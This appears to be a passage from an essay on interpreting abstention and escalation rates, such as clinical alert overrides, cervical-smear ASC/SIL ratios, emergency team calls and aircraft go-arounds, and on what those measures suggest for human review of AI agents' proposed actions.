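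These verdicts do seem to correlate with harm. In one intensive care study, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But reviewers often accepted a doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor", and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed the monitoring took place.

Even doctors who often override alerts may usually be right. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, took eight overridden drug interaction alerts from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The study had no similar sample from prescribers who seldom overrode alerts, so it can't show whether the high rates reflected better or worse judgement.

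A study from an emergency department in Seoul shows how little such percentages can reveal about attention. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, examined 382 alerts of 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. The doctors overrode 93 per cent of them, and the reviewers judged 92 per cent of all their responses appropriate:

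| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not decide whether the response was appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately in 353 cases. If they had ignored every alert, they would have been right in about 354. They scored well because the software was wrong so often that overriding it was nearly always correct. They overrode more than half of the 28 relevant alerts. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few relevant alerts and because the reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

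The hospital's logs also undercounted overrides. The sample included 182 alerts that the doctors had apparently obeyed. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that doctors had often cancelled the prescription and then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. The published totals imply that about 155 of the 182 were really overrides. A company that counts abstentions could instead overcount them if a clerk escalates a payment and then approves it before the director replies.

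### From overrides to abstentions

A person who overrides a system claims to have a better answer, but someone can abstain just because they think the case deserves another look. The same doubts can therefore lead to poor overrides and useful abstentions.

Suppose an AI system recommends approving 1,000 payments, of which 25 are bad. A clerk doubts 50 of them, and 20 of those 50 are bad. If she rejects all 50, she wrongly rejects 30 good payments, whereas approving all 50 would have let through 20 bad ones. If rejecting a good payment does as much harm as approving a bad one, her overrides make the outcome worse. But if she escalates the 50 to a director who can determine which are bad, the director finds 20 bad payments. In 50 payments chosen at random, the director would find only one or two.

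The child-welfare study is weak evidence that this happens in practice. Screening in a call is much like asking for evidence, since a social worker visits before the agency decides whether to open a case. Screening out a call marked mandatory is a final decision against the tool. Workers were better at identifying wrong scores when correcting them meant screening a call in (almost 60 per cent against about 30) than when it meant screening one out (43 per cent against somewhat less than 34). But the difference may have other causes. Screening out a marked call required a supervisor's approval, and a score that was too low because the tool had missed a family's history may have been easier to spot.

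The bail study is less encouraging. If a judge's overrides are no better than random, her doubts don't help identify which defendants are dangerous. She would do less damage if she could escalate those cases instead of deciding them herself, but her colleagues would be reviewing a random sample, like the cases Dan held back in the earlier example.

Better AI systems will probably make successful overrides rarer. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model instead of the simple points system, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 per cent. Abstaining can still be worthwhile even if no reviewer predicts better than the system, provided that whoever takes over the case can get information the system lacks, as a clerk does when she telephones the supplier.

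## Medicine: uncertain diagnoses and emergency calls

Medicine offers more direct evidence about abstention than studies of overrides do. In two areas, hospitals and laboratories count how often staff withhold a definite diagnosis or call for help, and later tests or a patient's sudden decline often reveal what the staff missed.

### A verdict for uncertain smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory examines for cancer and its early signs. In the United States, a screener (cytotechnologist) looks through each slide under a microscope. Some slides show a squamous intraepithelial lesion (SIL), a definite abnormal growth that may be low-grade or high-grade. Others contain odd-looking cells that could come from such a lesion or from something harmless, and the verdict for these is "atypical squamous cells" (ASC).

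An ASC verdict is a form of abstention. US rules require a pathologist to confirm every slide that a screener considers potentially abnormal, so her ASC verdict escalates the case. If the pathologist can't decide either, ASC becomes the final result, and the patient's doctor has to look for more evidence. A SIL verdict also goes to the pathologist, but it is closer to a rejection, because the screener has made up her mind.

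Too many ASC verdicts send healthy women for further tests, and too few may mean that screeners are missing disease. Laboratories therefore monitor the ASC/SIL ratio, the number of uncertain verdicts divided by the number of definite ones. *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology*, a Belgian study, explains that a laboratory with more high-risk patients should see more of both verdicts, so the ratio should depend less on the patients than the ASC rate does. The study cites a recommended maximum of 3, above which a laboratory may be overusing the ASC verdict, and a suggestion that a ratio below 1.5 might indicate missed disease.

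The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which inspects and accredits laboratories, publishes benchmarks for the ratio. Based on laboratories' 2021 case volumes, the median was 1.5 for conventional smears, 2.0 for ThinPrep and 1.8 for SurePath (Henry and Roberson, 2023). ThinPrep and SurePath are methods that first suspend the cells in liquid. A laboratory that reports ASC on 4 per cent of its slides and SIL or cancer on 3 per cent has a ratio of 1.3. One laboratory in ten reported ASC-US, the more common of the two kinds of ASC verdict, on more than 11.7 per cent of its ThinPrep slides.

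According to Roberson and Tabbara (2022), a laboratory with an outlying ratio must take corrective action when appropriate. *The Role of Monitoring Interpretive Rates, Concordance Between Cytotechnologist and Pathologist Interpretations* (Clary, Davey and colleagues, 2013) describes a CAP survey on the use of such measures. About 80 per cent of 528 laboratories monitored their overall ratio, and 61 per cent monitored it for individual screeners. Of those who rated its usefulness, 53.5 per cent called it very useful, the highest share for any rate in the survey.

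Little evidence supported this confidence. Clary and colleagues describe the published data on monitoring such rates as scant. They cite a clinical trial in which several laboratories with ratios of 1.5 or less caught fewer than half of the cases of high-grade precancer or worse. The average American laboratory then had a ratio of about 1.5, so a laboratory could match the average and still miss most such cases.

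### Comparing uncertainty with the catch rate

A laboratory has to measure the catch rate before it can tell whether the ratio tracks it. Most American laboratories try to do this by having someone recheck slides that a screener called negative. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) explain in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* why this method overstates the catch rate. The second look finds only about 30 per cent of the missed slides, and in one trial it found none of the more serious ones. If screeners miss 20 of 100 abnormal slides, colleagues who recheck every negative will find about 6 of the 20. The laboratory will then calculate a catch rate of 80 out of 86, or 93 per cent, when the true figure is 80 per cent.

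Renshaw and colleagues used rapid prescreening instead. At a hospital laboratory in Montreal, one screener looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded whether it needed review. A different screener then examined it fully without knowing the first screener's answer. If either flagged the slide, it ended up with a pathologist, whose verdict counted as correct. The team screened 51,792 routine smears this way over 16 months, excluding patients already known to be at high risk.

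The quick look misses many abnormal slides, but the laboratory can estimate how many by counting the slides that full screening caught and the quick look missed. It can then scale up the full-screening errors that the quick look exposes. If the quick look catches 40 abnormal slides and full screening misses 6 of them, the laboratory estimates that full screening misses 15 per cent of all abnormal slides, including those that neither person noticed. This works if the two people err independently. If some slides are hard for everyone, both people will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimated catch rate for full screening will still be too high.

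By this method, the laboratory caught 85 per cent of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88 per cent in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. Renshaw and colleagues calculated how strongly screeners' catch rates correlated with three numbers that a laboratory can easily count. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

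| | First eight months | Next eight months | Selected screeners from the next eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of the group | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| Number of screeners | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Correlation of catch rate with ASC rate | .84 | .54 | −.02 |
| Correlation with ASC/SIL ratio | .67 | .64 | −.01 |
| Correlation with all abnormal verdicts | .83 | .28 | −.03 |

(The paper's abstract puts the ratio's first correlation at .83 or more, but its table gives .67.)

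The uncertain verdicts predicted the catch rate well when the laboratory was missing many abnormal slides, but were useless among screeners who missed few. Renshaw and colleagues explain that mistakes have a large effect on the rates only when there are many of them. If 3.5 per cent of slides are truly abnormal, a screener who catches 64 per cent of them will flag about 1.3 percentage points fewer slides than one who catches them all, which is enough to stand out. A screener who catches 90 per cent will flag only 0.35 points fewer. Among the selected screeners, the rate of abnormal verdicts had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so personal habits would hide that difference.

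The exact numbers are imprecise. With 11 screeners, a measured correlation of .84 is compatible with a true correlation from about .5 to .96. With 15, a measured .54 is compatible with anything from almost zero to about .8, so the fall from .84 to .54 could easily be chance. Some of the catch rates were also rough, because the least busy screener read 281 slides, which would include only about nine abnormal ones at the laboratory's average rate.

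The figure of −.02 needs even more caution, because Renshaw and colleagues chose those 11 screeners to produce a group with a catch rate of 95 per cent, and none caught less than 90 per cent. When everyone in a group has nearly the same catch rate, nothing can correlate strongly with it. The figure shows that the ASC rate can't rank good screeners, but it comes from selected screeners, not from a laboratory that had improved.

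The catch rate in this study also overlaps with the uncertain calls it was meant to check. A slide counted as abnormal if the pathologists' final verdict was ASC or worse, and in the first period about two-thirds of abnormal verdicts were ASC. The catch rate therefore mostly measured how many uncertain slides a screener noticed, and a screener who readily calls slides uncertain will do well on it. There were too few definite lesions to calculate a separate catch rate for them. Clary and colleagues quote a laboratory professional's observation that screeners who miss ASC also tend to miss high-grade lesions, and they say the literature supports this. If so, the overlap is less of a problem, but the Montreal study can't confirm that pattern.

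A low ASC rate may still be a useful warning. In the first period, a rate below 1.3 per cent identified every screener with a catch rate under 85 per cent and nobody else. Renshaw and colleagues report that a cut-off of 1.2 per cent worked equally well in the second period. But they also list an ASC rate of 0.8 per cent within the selected group, whose members all had catch rates of at least 90 per cent, so that cut-off must have flagged at least one good screener. They chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, which makes any cut-off look better than it would in new data. The best cut-off for the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.0 between the two periods, so a manager who kept using 1.6 would have been applying a cut-off close to the average screener's ratio of 1.7.

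In *ASC/SIL ratio for cytotechnologists*, Renshaw, Auger and colleagues (2010) surveyed 78 screeners in nine laboratories and also found large differences in style, with ratios from 0.6 to 4.5. About a third were below 1.5, the suggested warning level. In laboratories where a computer always directed screeners to the parts of the slide worth examining, only 1 of 20 screeners had a ratio that low, compared with 14 of 34 where no computer did so. The ratio had no detectable relationship with workload. These results suggest that an abstention rate is easier to interpret when reviewers examine cases in the same way, because less of the variation comes from habit.

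Whole laboratories also differ, even with similar patients. *Interlaboratory variation in the performance of liquid-based cytology* reports on ATHENA, a trial in which four large American laboratories examined smears from 46,887 women. The laboratories called between 3.8 and 9.9 per cent of smears abnormal, and caught between 42 and 73 per cent of cases of high-grade precancer or worse. Disease was about equally common among each laboratory's patients, so the base rate can't explain either range. The laboratories must have differed in skill, in threshold or in both. As with the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia and missed more of it, the number of abnormal verdicts isn't enough to determine which.

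### Checking the doubts against a virus test

Pathologists can check whether uncertain verdicts on cervical smears were justified by using a laboratory test for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which cause nearly all cervical cancer. The test does not require anyone to interpret the cells. If most of a pathologist's uncertain smears come from infected women, she has probably seen real abnormalities, but if few do, she may be calling normal smears uncertain out of habit.

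*Using the Rate of Positive High-Risk HPV Test Results for ASC-US* (Cibas, Zou and colleagues, 2008) compared nine pathologists' ratios of uncertain to definite verdicts with the share of their uncertain smears that tested positive for HPV. In 2006, the ratios ranged from 0.82 to 3.68, and the HPV-positive shares ranged from 29.6 to 61.8 per cent, with an average of 45.8 per cent. The results for 2005 were similar. Over both years, the two measures had only a slight negative correlation, so a pathologist's ratio was a poor predictor of how often her doubts were justified.

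Together, the measures distinguish pathologists who look the same on the ratio alone. Suppose two pathologists both have a high ratio of 3.5. If 55 per cent of the first pathologist's uncertain smears are HPV-positive, she is probably noticing real changes and may be too reluctant to call them definite. If only 30 per cent of the second pathologist's uncertain smears are HPV-positive, he is probably sending many healthy women for tests. A manager would be right to tell him to abstain less, but the same instruction could make her work worse.

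Even a share of 30 per cent is better than chance. In the ATHENA laboratories, between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of all women tested positive for HPV. If a pathologist called smears uncertain at random, as Dan picked payments in the earlier example, about the same share of those smears should come from women with HPV. The patients in the two studies may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even the least selective of the nine pathologists was more likely to call a smear uncertain when the woman had HPV.

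The virus test can also reveal abstentions that should have happened. *Using the ASC:SIL ratio, human papillomavirus, and interobserver variability* (Chebib, Rao and colleagues, 2013) studied five pathologists in specialist training. Of the smears that a trainee called negative but a senior pathologist called uncertain, 33.2 per cent were HPV-positive, more than the researchers expected among truly negative smears. The trainees had apparently been too confident, and their average ASC:SIL ratio was low, at 1.15. A company could run a similar check by phoning suppliers about a random sample of the payments its clerks approved, as well as about those they queried. If wrong accounts were as common in the sample as among the queried payments, the clerks' doubts would not be helping to find them.

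A positive HPV test does not prove that a woman has a disease, because most infections clear up on their own. In *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*, Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues (2022) analysed a pilot in six laboratories in England. In the older system, staff read the smear first and ordered an HPV test if it was borderline. Women who tested positive then had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Of those examined after a borderline smear, 21 per cent had high-grade precancer or worse. They made up about 12 per cent of all such cases found by direct referral. The laboratories would have missed these cases at that stage if they had called every borderline smear normal.

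In the newer system, the HPV test came first, and staff read smears only from women they knew to be infected. This made them more willing to report doubt. Borderline results that led directly to colposcopy rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent of all women screened, while high-grade results hardly changed. The extra borderline results led to findings of disease as often as the old ones, since 22 per cent of the women examined after a borderline smear had high-grade precancer or worse. Direct referral detected 16.4 cases per 1,000 women screened, up from 14.5.

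This is one of the clearer examples of a higher abstention rate accompanying better review, and better information apparently caused both. But among women aged 50 to 64, detection stayed at 3.0 per 1,000 even though borderline verdicts also became more common. Laboratories that referred more women immediately also referred fewer at a repeat test a year or more later, so part of the benefit was finding the same disease sooner. The researchers adjusted for age, laboratory and local deprivation, but they did not assign women to the two systems at random.

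Knowing the result in advance spoils the HPV test as a check on the pathologist. If she can see which women are infected, she can reserve her uncertain verdicts for them, which raises the share of those verdicts that are HPV-positive even if she reads the cells no better than before. According to Henry and Roberson, pathologists in 43.9 per cent of American laboratories routinely know the HPV result before they sign out a smear taken with an HPV test. In 28.6 per cent, screeners know it before they start. A check on human reviewers of AI systems would have the same weakness if they could see its result before deciding.

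Laboratories also use checks other than the ratio. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports on a more recent CAP survey, in which 88.5 per cent of laboratories tracked how often screeners and pathologists disagreed. The most common check for pathologists was to review cases in which the smear and a later tissue sample gave significantly different results.

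### When different patients arrive

The ratio was meant to depend less than the raw rate does on who the patients are, but HPV testing has weakened that advantage. *ASC/SIL Ratio Benchmarks Should be Stratified by Human Papillomavirus Status* (2024) reports that one laboratory's overall ratio in 2023 was 3.00, the recommended maximum. The ratio was 2.24 among HPV-positive women and 8.19 among HPV-negative women. HPV vaccination made no detectable difference.

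If that laboratory began testing for HPV first and reading smears only from infected women, its ratio would fall from 3.00 to about 2.24 without anyone reading a slide differently. An inspector might conclude that its pathologists had become more decisive. *Prevalence of non 16/18 high risk human papilloma virus* (2024) found that the ratio also varies with the type of HPV, and recommends that laboratories report, alongside the ratio, how common HPV and its types are among their patients.

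CAP has responded by separating the two groups. In the survey behind the 2021 benchmarks, only 9.6 per cent of laboratories said they read smears from HPV-first screening, and CAP left out two laboratories that got more than a quarter of their slides from it. Of the respondents, 46.8 per cent included results from HPV-first screening in their overall statistics, and 27.7 per cent were unsure whether they did. CAP Today, the College's magazine, reports that the accreditation checklist now excludes these slides from the statistics that laboratories must keep.

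The same caution applies to AI agents when software such as Anthropic's auto mode decides which actions a person sees, because a benchmark from when users saw every request no longer fits.

### Calling the emergency team

A patient whose breathing is failing cannot wait a few days for a second opinion, as a smear can. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, usually called a medical emergency team when a doctor leads it. Ward staff can call the team when a patient's pulse, blood pressure or other vital signs cross set limits, and it is supposed to arrive before the patient's heart stops. A nurse who calls the team is escalating, so the number of calls per 1,000 admissions is close to an abstention rate.

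Established teams have reported 25.8 calls per 1,000 admissions in Pittsburgh, 40.3 in Ottawa, 40.6 at a Melbourne teaching hospital and 56.4 in Sydney. Some intensive care specialists compare the call rate to the dose of a drug, because a team that staff call too seldom will have no visible effect. They argue that calls should be at least as frequent as the events the team is there to prevent.

This is the ceiling argument from the theory of abstention rates, applied to patients. A high enough call rate removes the ceiling, but staff may still call for the wrong patients.

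Several hospitals had fewer cardiac arrests as calls increased. In Pittsburgh, objective criteria for calling the team raised the call rate from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, and arrests fell by 17 per cent. At the Melbourne teaching hospital, there was an estimated one fewer arrest for every 17 additional calls. Arrests there were most common overnight, when staff called the team least, and least common in the evening, when they called it most.

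None of this shows that the calls prevented the arrests. Hospitals that set up a team usually train their staff as well, and better-trained nurses may prevent some arrests without calling anyone. Wards have fewer staff at night, so a patient may deteriorate unnoticed, which would produce both fewer calls and more arrests. The team may also change which deaths are recorded as arrests. If it visits a dying patient and agrees with the family not to attempt resuscitation, nobody calls the arrest team when the patient's heart stops. This may well be better care, but it lowers the number of recorded arrests without anyone living longer.

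The relationship also depends on who answers the call. Of 14 studies that reported better results after a hospital introduced a team, 13 involved a doctor-led team, which can start treatment or move a patient to intensive care more quickly than a team without a doctor. The studies were not designed to compare the two kinds of team, and some nurse-led services are part of a longer chain of escalation, so their own effect is hard to isolate. Still, the same number of calls is more useful when the team can act immediately than when it has to call someone else.

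### A trial with too few calls

The MERIT trial randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team and the other 11 to continue as before. Emergency calls increased in the hospitals with teams, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Supporters of the dose argument point to how few calls were made. During the six months of the trial, the hospitals with teams made only 8.3 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, including calls to patients who had already had an arrest. Studies have found serious adverse events in 2.9 to 17 per cent of hospital admissions. Even at the lowest rate, 8.3 calls could have reached fewer than a third of the patients affected. This comparison is rough, because many adverse events, such as a wrong prescription, would not have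 triggered a call. More direct evidence is that, for most of the patients who had an arrest, nobody had called the team beforehand.

MERIT therefore tested whether giving staff a team to call helps, and found no clear benefit. It didn't test what would happen if they called the team as often as staff in Sydney did. Too few calls is a reasonable explanation of the result. But if researchers always attribute a missing benefit to too few calls, and a benefit to enough calls, no result could count against the team. Only a trial that achieved a high call rate could settle the question.

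In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), Chen, Bellomo, Flabouris and their colleagues looked for an answer in the same data by analysing all 23 hospitals together, with 741,744 admissions. For each hospital, they calculated the share of emergency team calls that were early calls rather than responses to an arrest or a death. Hospitals with a larger share of early calls had fewer cardiac arrests and fewer unexpected deaths.

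Part of this result may follow from the way the share is calculated. Arrests are in the outcome, but calls to arrests are also in the denominator of the share. Here are three imaginary hospitals:

| Per 1,000 admissions | Early calls | Calls to arrests | Early calls as a share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Hospital C | 5 | 2 | 71% |

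Staff at B call early twice as often as staff at A, but B has just as many arrests. C has the same number of early calls as A but half as many arrests, perhaps because its patients are younger. B and C therefore have the same share of early calls, which is larger than A's. If the 23 hospitals differed in the way A and C do, those with a larger share of early calls would have fewer arrests even if the team had never helped a patient.

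The analysis is only partly circular, because the share also rises when staff make more early calls, and the same pattern would appear if those calls prevented arrests. Circularity affects the finding on unexpected deaths less, since a death is not automatically an arrest call, although many unexpected deaths begin with one. A fairer test would compare arrests with early calls per 1,000 admissions, a rate that does not include arrests. That test would also be biased, because hospitals with sicker patients should have more calls and more arrests, which could make the team look harmful.

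Chen and colleagues also gave up the main strength of the original trial, because hospitals were randomly assigned to get a team but not to have staff who called early. Wards with enough experienced nurses may both notice problems sooner and prevent more arrests by other means. The analysis is compatible with the dose argument but adds little to it. An organisation that reported early escalations as a share of all its incidents and escalations would have the same arithmetic problem, because that share would rise whenever incidents fell for any reason.

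### When nobody calls

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Rapid response system activation* defines the call rate as the number of calls per 1,000 separations (completed episodes of hospital care). It classifies the rate as a process measure and recommends it mainly as information about the team's workload. A high rate may mean that staff are identifying deteriorating patients and getting them reviewed promptly, which is desirable. It may also mean that the hospital has failed to prevent or detect deterioration in other ways.

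The guidance, whose references go up to 2011, finds some evidence that more calls are associated with better results in hospitals where staff have a single team to call. It finds no evidence about the best rate of calls for hospitals with several levels of response, such as a senior nurse first and a doctor next. It also advises hospitals to examine patient groups with different arrangements separately, for example adults, children and maternity patients.

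The commission pairs the call rate with a measure that is easier to interpret. *Failed escalation with mortality* counts patients who died in hospital within 24 hours of staff recording a reason to escalate that nobody acted on. It excludes patients for whom doctors had already decided to limit treatment. This measure is also a rate per 1,000 separations, and a low rate is desirable.

This measure works because the hospital decided in advance which signs require a call. An investigator can compare the patient's chart with those criteria to see whether a call was due, without guessing what the nurse noticed or how worried she was. A call rate of 40 per 1,000 doesn't show whether the patients for whom nobody called should have had a call.

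A company could apply the same idea to the payments its AI agent proposes. Suppose it discovers that eight of the 10,000 payments in a year were fraudulent. Five were failed escalations, because the file showed a new bank account and the clerk did not make the call to the supplier that the company's rules required. The other three contained nothing the rules told the clerk to query, so the company should review its rules, or what the file shows, before it blames her for inattention. The abstention rate alone would not distinguish these two problems.

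The measure leaves out patients who survive a missed warning, and deaths of this kind should be rare enough that the rate fluctuates in a small hospital. It also depends on staff recording the warning. If a nurse skips the midnight blood pressure check, the chart may contain no reason to escalate, and a patient who dies by morning won't count as a failed escalation.

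## Aviation: abandoned landings

A hospital can count failed escalations only if staff recorded the warning signs. An airliner records its speed, height and rate of descent on every flight, so an airline can tell when a crew should have abandoned a landing even if the crew noticed nothing wrong.

Pilots call a broken-off landing a go-around. The crew adds power, climbs away and either tries again or flies to another airport. This is a form of abstention because the crew postpones the landing. The crew judges its own flying rather than a machine's output, so the useful comparison with AI review is in how airlines measure abstention.

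### Rules for when to abstain

Airlines give crews written criteria for a "stable" approach. By a set height, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. *Regulatory guidance for stabilised approach criteria*, from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB), gives examples of 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots fly by instruments and 500 feet when they can fly by sight. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, lists typical limits, such as a speed no more than 10 to 20 knots above the reference landing speed and a descent no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft breaks any limit below the set height.

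The rule has exceptions. According to AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lets a captain continue if a specific hazard, such as a technical fault or the position of another aircraft, makes going around more dangerous. The CAA does not accept schedule pressure or unease about the manoeuvre as reasons.

Most airlines also have flight data monitoring software, which compares recordings with the limits and can classify an approach as stable or unstable whatever the crew decided. The recordings also show whether the crew went around, so the airline can calculate its compliance rate, the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around. This is an abstention rate for only the cases where the rules called for abstention.

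### Three go-arounds in a hundred unstable approaches

The compliance rate is very low. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the final report of a project for the Flight Safety Foundation, put unstable approaches at about 4 per cent of the total and go-arounds at about 3 per cent of those. The first row of the table shows what this means for 1,000 approaches, and the other rows show what would happen if crews or approaches changed:

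| Per 1,000 approaches | Unstable approaches | Compliance rate | Go-arounds for instability | Unstable landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 38.8 |
| Crews comply twice as often | 40 | 6% | 2.4 | 37.6 |
| Twice as many approaches are unstable | 80 | 3% | 2.4 | 77.6 |
| Full compliance | 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 |

The number of go-arounds doubles both when crews comply more often and when more approaches are unstable. The compliance rate distinguishes the two cases, but it stays at 3 per cent in the third row even though unstable landings have doubled. An airline therefore needs to know how many approaches are unstable as well as how crews respond to them.

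A count of all go-arounds is even less informative, because crews also go around for other reasons, such as another aircraft still on the runway. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a study by US government and industry, found that pilots initiated about 70 per cent of go-arounds, roughly a third of those because of instability. Instability therefore accounted for about a quarter of all go-arounds, so if crews abandoned unstable approaches twice as often, the total would rise by only about a quarter.

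The compliance rate also depends on how many limits an aircraft has to break before the software classifies an approach as unstable. Blajev and Curtis describe a US definition that requires more than two, although most airlines' rules require a go-around after one. Including approaches with only one or two breaches would add milder cases. Crews are probably even more likely to land from those, so the compliance rate might be lower still.

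Crews abandon the worst unstable approaches more often than others, but they still land from more than four in five of them. In US data from 2015 to 2018, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that 3 per cent of unstable approaches ended in a go-around, compared with 16 per cent of "egregious" ones. The team's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) put the rate at less than 5 per cent for unstable approaches and, after a recent rise, 18 per cent for egregious ones.

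In August 2026, the UK CAA's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) reported an increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. Without the total number of unstable approaches, that increase doesn't establish that compliance fell. Crews may have gone around less often, but the number could also have risen because more approaches were unstable or because there were more flights.

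### Why crews continue and managers do not intervene

The Foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously about the last time an approach was unstable at or below the height where the rule applied. In the past five years, some had always landed from such approaches and others had always gone around. The project randomly assigned pilots who had done both to recall one or the other, so that the comparison would not simply be between bold pilots and cautious ones. These two randomly assigned groups made up 36 and 16 per cent of the sample, so unless the project deliberately assigned more pilots to one, many must have dropped out of the other.

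Pilots recalling a landing rated the risk from the instability 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those recalling a go-around. Some of this difference was probably justified, because those who landed had more often flown in good visibility and less often faced a wet or icy runway. But crews that landed also talked less about going around, and fewer than half had discussed it.

The pilots who landed said they were influenced mostly by their ability to cope. Their top four reasons concerned their own experience and how well the crew worked together (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013, *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*). They gave some weight to pressure from colleagues and to reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around, but very little to company pressure. Many also disagreed with the limits. At 1,000 feet, more than 80 per cent of pilots saw no need to go around merely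 because the aircraft was 10 knots above its reference speed.

The pilots gave these accounts from memory, after they knew how the flight had ended. According to slides from the Flight Safety Foundation, psychological factors predicted the decision with 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for the aircraft's instability. But a pilot who remembers going around has a reason to remember the approach as dangerous. The random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because it determined which event pilots described, not what they had decided at the time. Curtis also worked for the Presage Group, which conducted the survey using its own psychological model.

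A second survey, of 128 airline managers, found that most did not know their airline's compliance rate. Those who gave a figure from their flight data put it at 44 per cent on average. That is hard to reconcile with an industry rate of 3 per cent, though a few may have been right, since a couple of airlines told the project privately that their crews complied almost every time. On average, the managers saw no great need for action. The response rate was low, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that the managers who answered were more concerned about the problem than those who did not.

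Airlines had the data to measure compliance, but many managers weren't using it. Some monitoring programs alerted managers only when an aircraft broke more than one limit, although the rules required crews to go around after breaking one. A crew could reasonably infer that nobody cared about a single breach.

Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines calculate their compliance rates, set targets, share both with crews, and follow up every unstable landing without punishing anyone. Targeting the compliance rate makes more sense than targeting the number of go-arounds, because an airline could meet a go-around target by flying worse approaches.

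### The danger of going around

Landing from an unstable approach usually ends well, but it is much riskier than landing from a stable one. In a study covering 16 years, 48 per cent of landing excursions, in which aircraft run off the side or end of the runway, followed unstable approaches. If about 4 per cent of approaches were unstable, an unstable approach was roughly 20 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. AIN reports that in the CAA's data from 2024 and 2025, continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely.

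Crews can fail to notice even a large increase in risk. If one in 10,000 stable approaches led to an adverse event, and continuing an unstable approach made such an event 100 times as likely, 99 of every 100 crews that continued would still see nothing go wrong. The CAA warns that crews and airlines can mistake these outcomes for evidence that the margin was acceptable.

Going around can also be dangerous. According to Blajev and Curtis, one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. Pilots get little practice, since a short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Late decisions may increase the risk. In a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports, crews had delayed the decision in 39 per cent of the high-risk cases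 and 8 per cent of the moderate-risk ones. The cases were not a random sample, and only 18 were high-risk.

Full compliance would make go-arounds far more common. Crews went around in 2.9 of every 1,000 approaches in a sample of almost 500,000 flights. If they also went around in the 38.8 per 1,000 where they now land from an unstable approach, the rate would rise to about 42 per 1,000. If one in ten go-arounds were still potentially hazardous, there would be about 4 potentially hazardous go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, compared with 0.3 now. More practice might make go-arounds safer, and the one-in-ten figure may be too high if crews mostly report go-arounds that went badly.

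Under Chow's rule, a crew should go around when the expected harm from landing exceeds the expected harm from going around. Blajev and Curtis accept the same principle. The available figures can't be used to determine when landing has the greater expected harm, because they count different kinds of event. For example, exceeding a speed limit for the flaps is less serious than leaving the runway, but a go-around can end in a fatal loss of control.

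### Changing the rule instead of the crews

If crews ignore a rule 97 per cent of the time, the rule may be wrong. Blajev and Curtis propose that crews make the final decision at 300 feet. Crews would check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet and could correct any deviation, but they would have to go around if the aircraft was still outside the limits at 300 feet.

Campbell and colleagues tested the idea in flight simulators. In the first experiment, 36 pilots had to land from approaches that started outside the usual limits at 500, 300 or 100 feet. Touchdowns were about equally good from 500 and 300 feet, but significantly worse from 100. In a later experiment, 24 pilots tried the new criteria and could go around. Fourteen found the criteria acceptable, though half would have changed the 300-foot height.

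The simulator probably made late corrections look easier than they are. In the first experiment, the researchers told pilots about each deviation before the run began, whereas a real crew has to notice it. The pilots also had no passengers or schedule to worry about. But the researchers deliberately made the landings difficult, with turbulence and a wet runway.

The CAA, by contrast, warns that a lower decision height in good visibility may encourage rushed approaches and leave less time to go around. At a descent rate of 900 feet per minute, an aircraft at 500 feet is about 33 seconds from the ground, and one at 300 feet is 20 seconds away. A lower height would prevent some unnecessary go-arounds, but the rest would start later.

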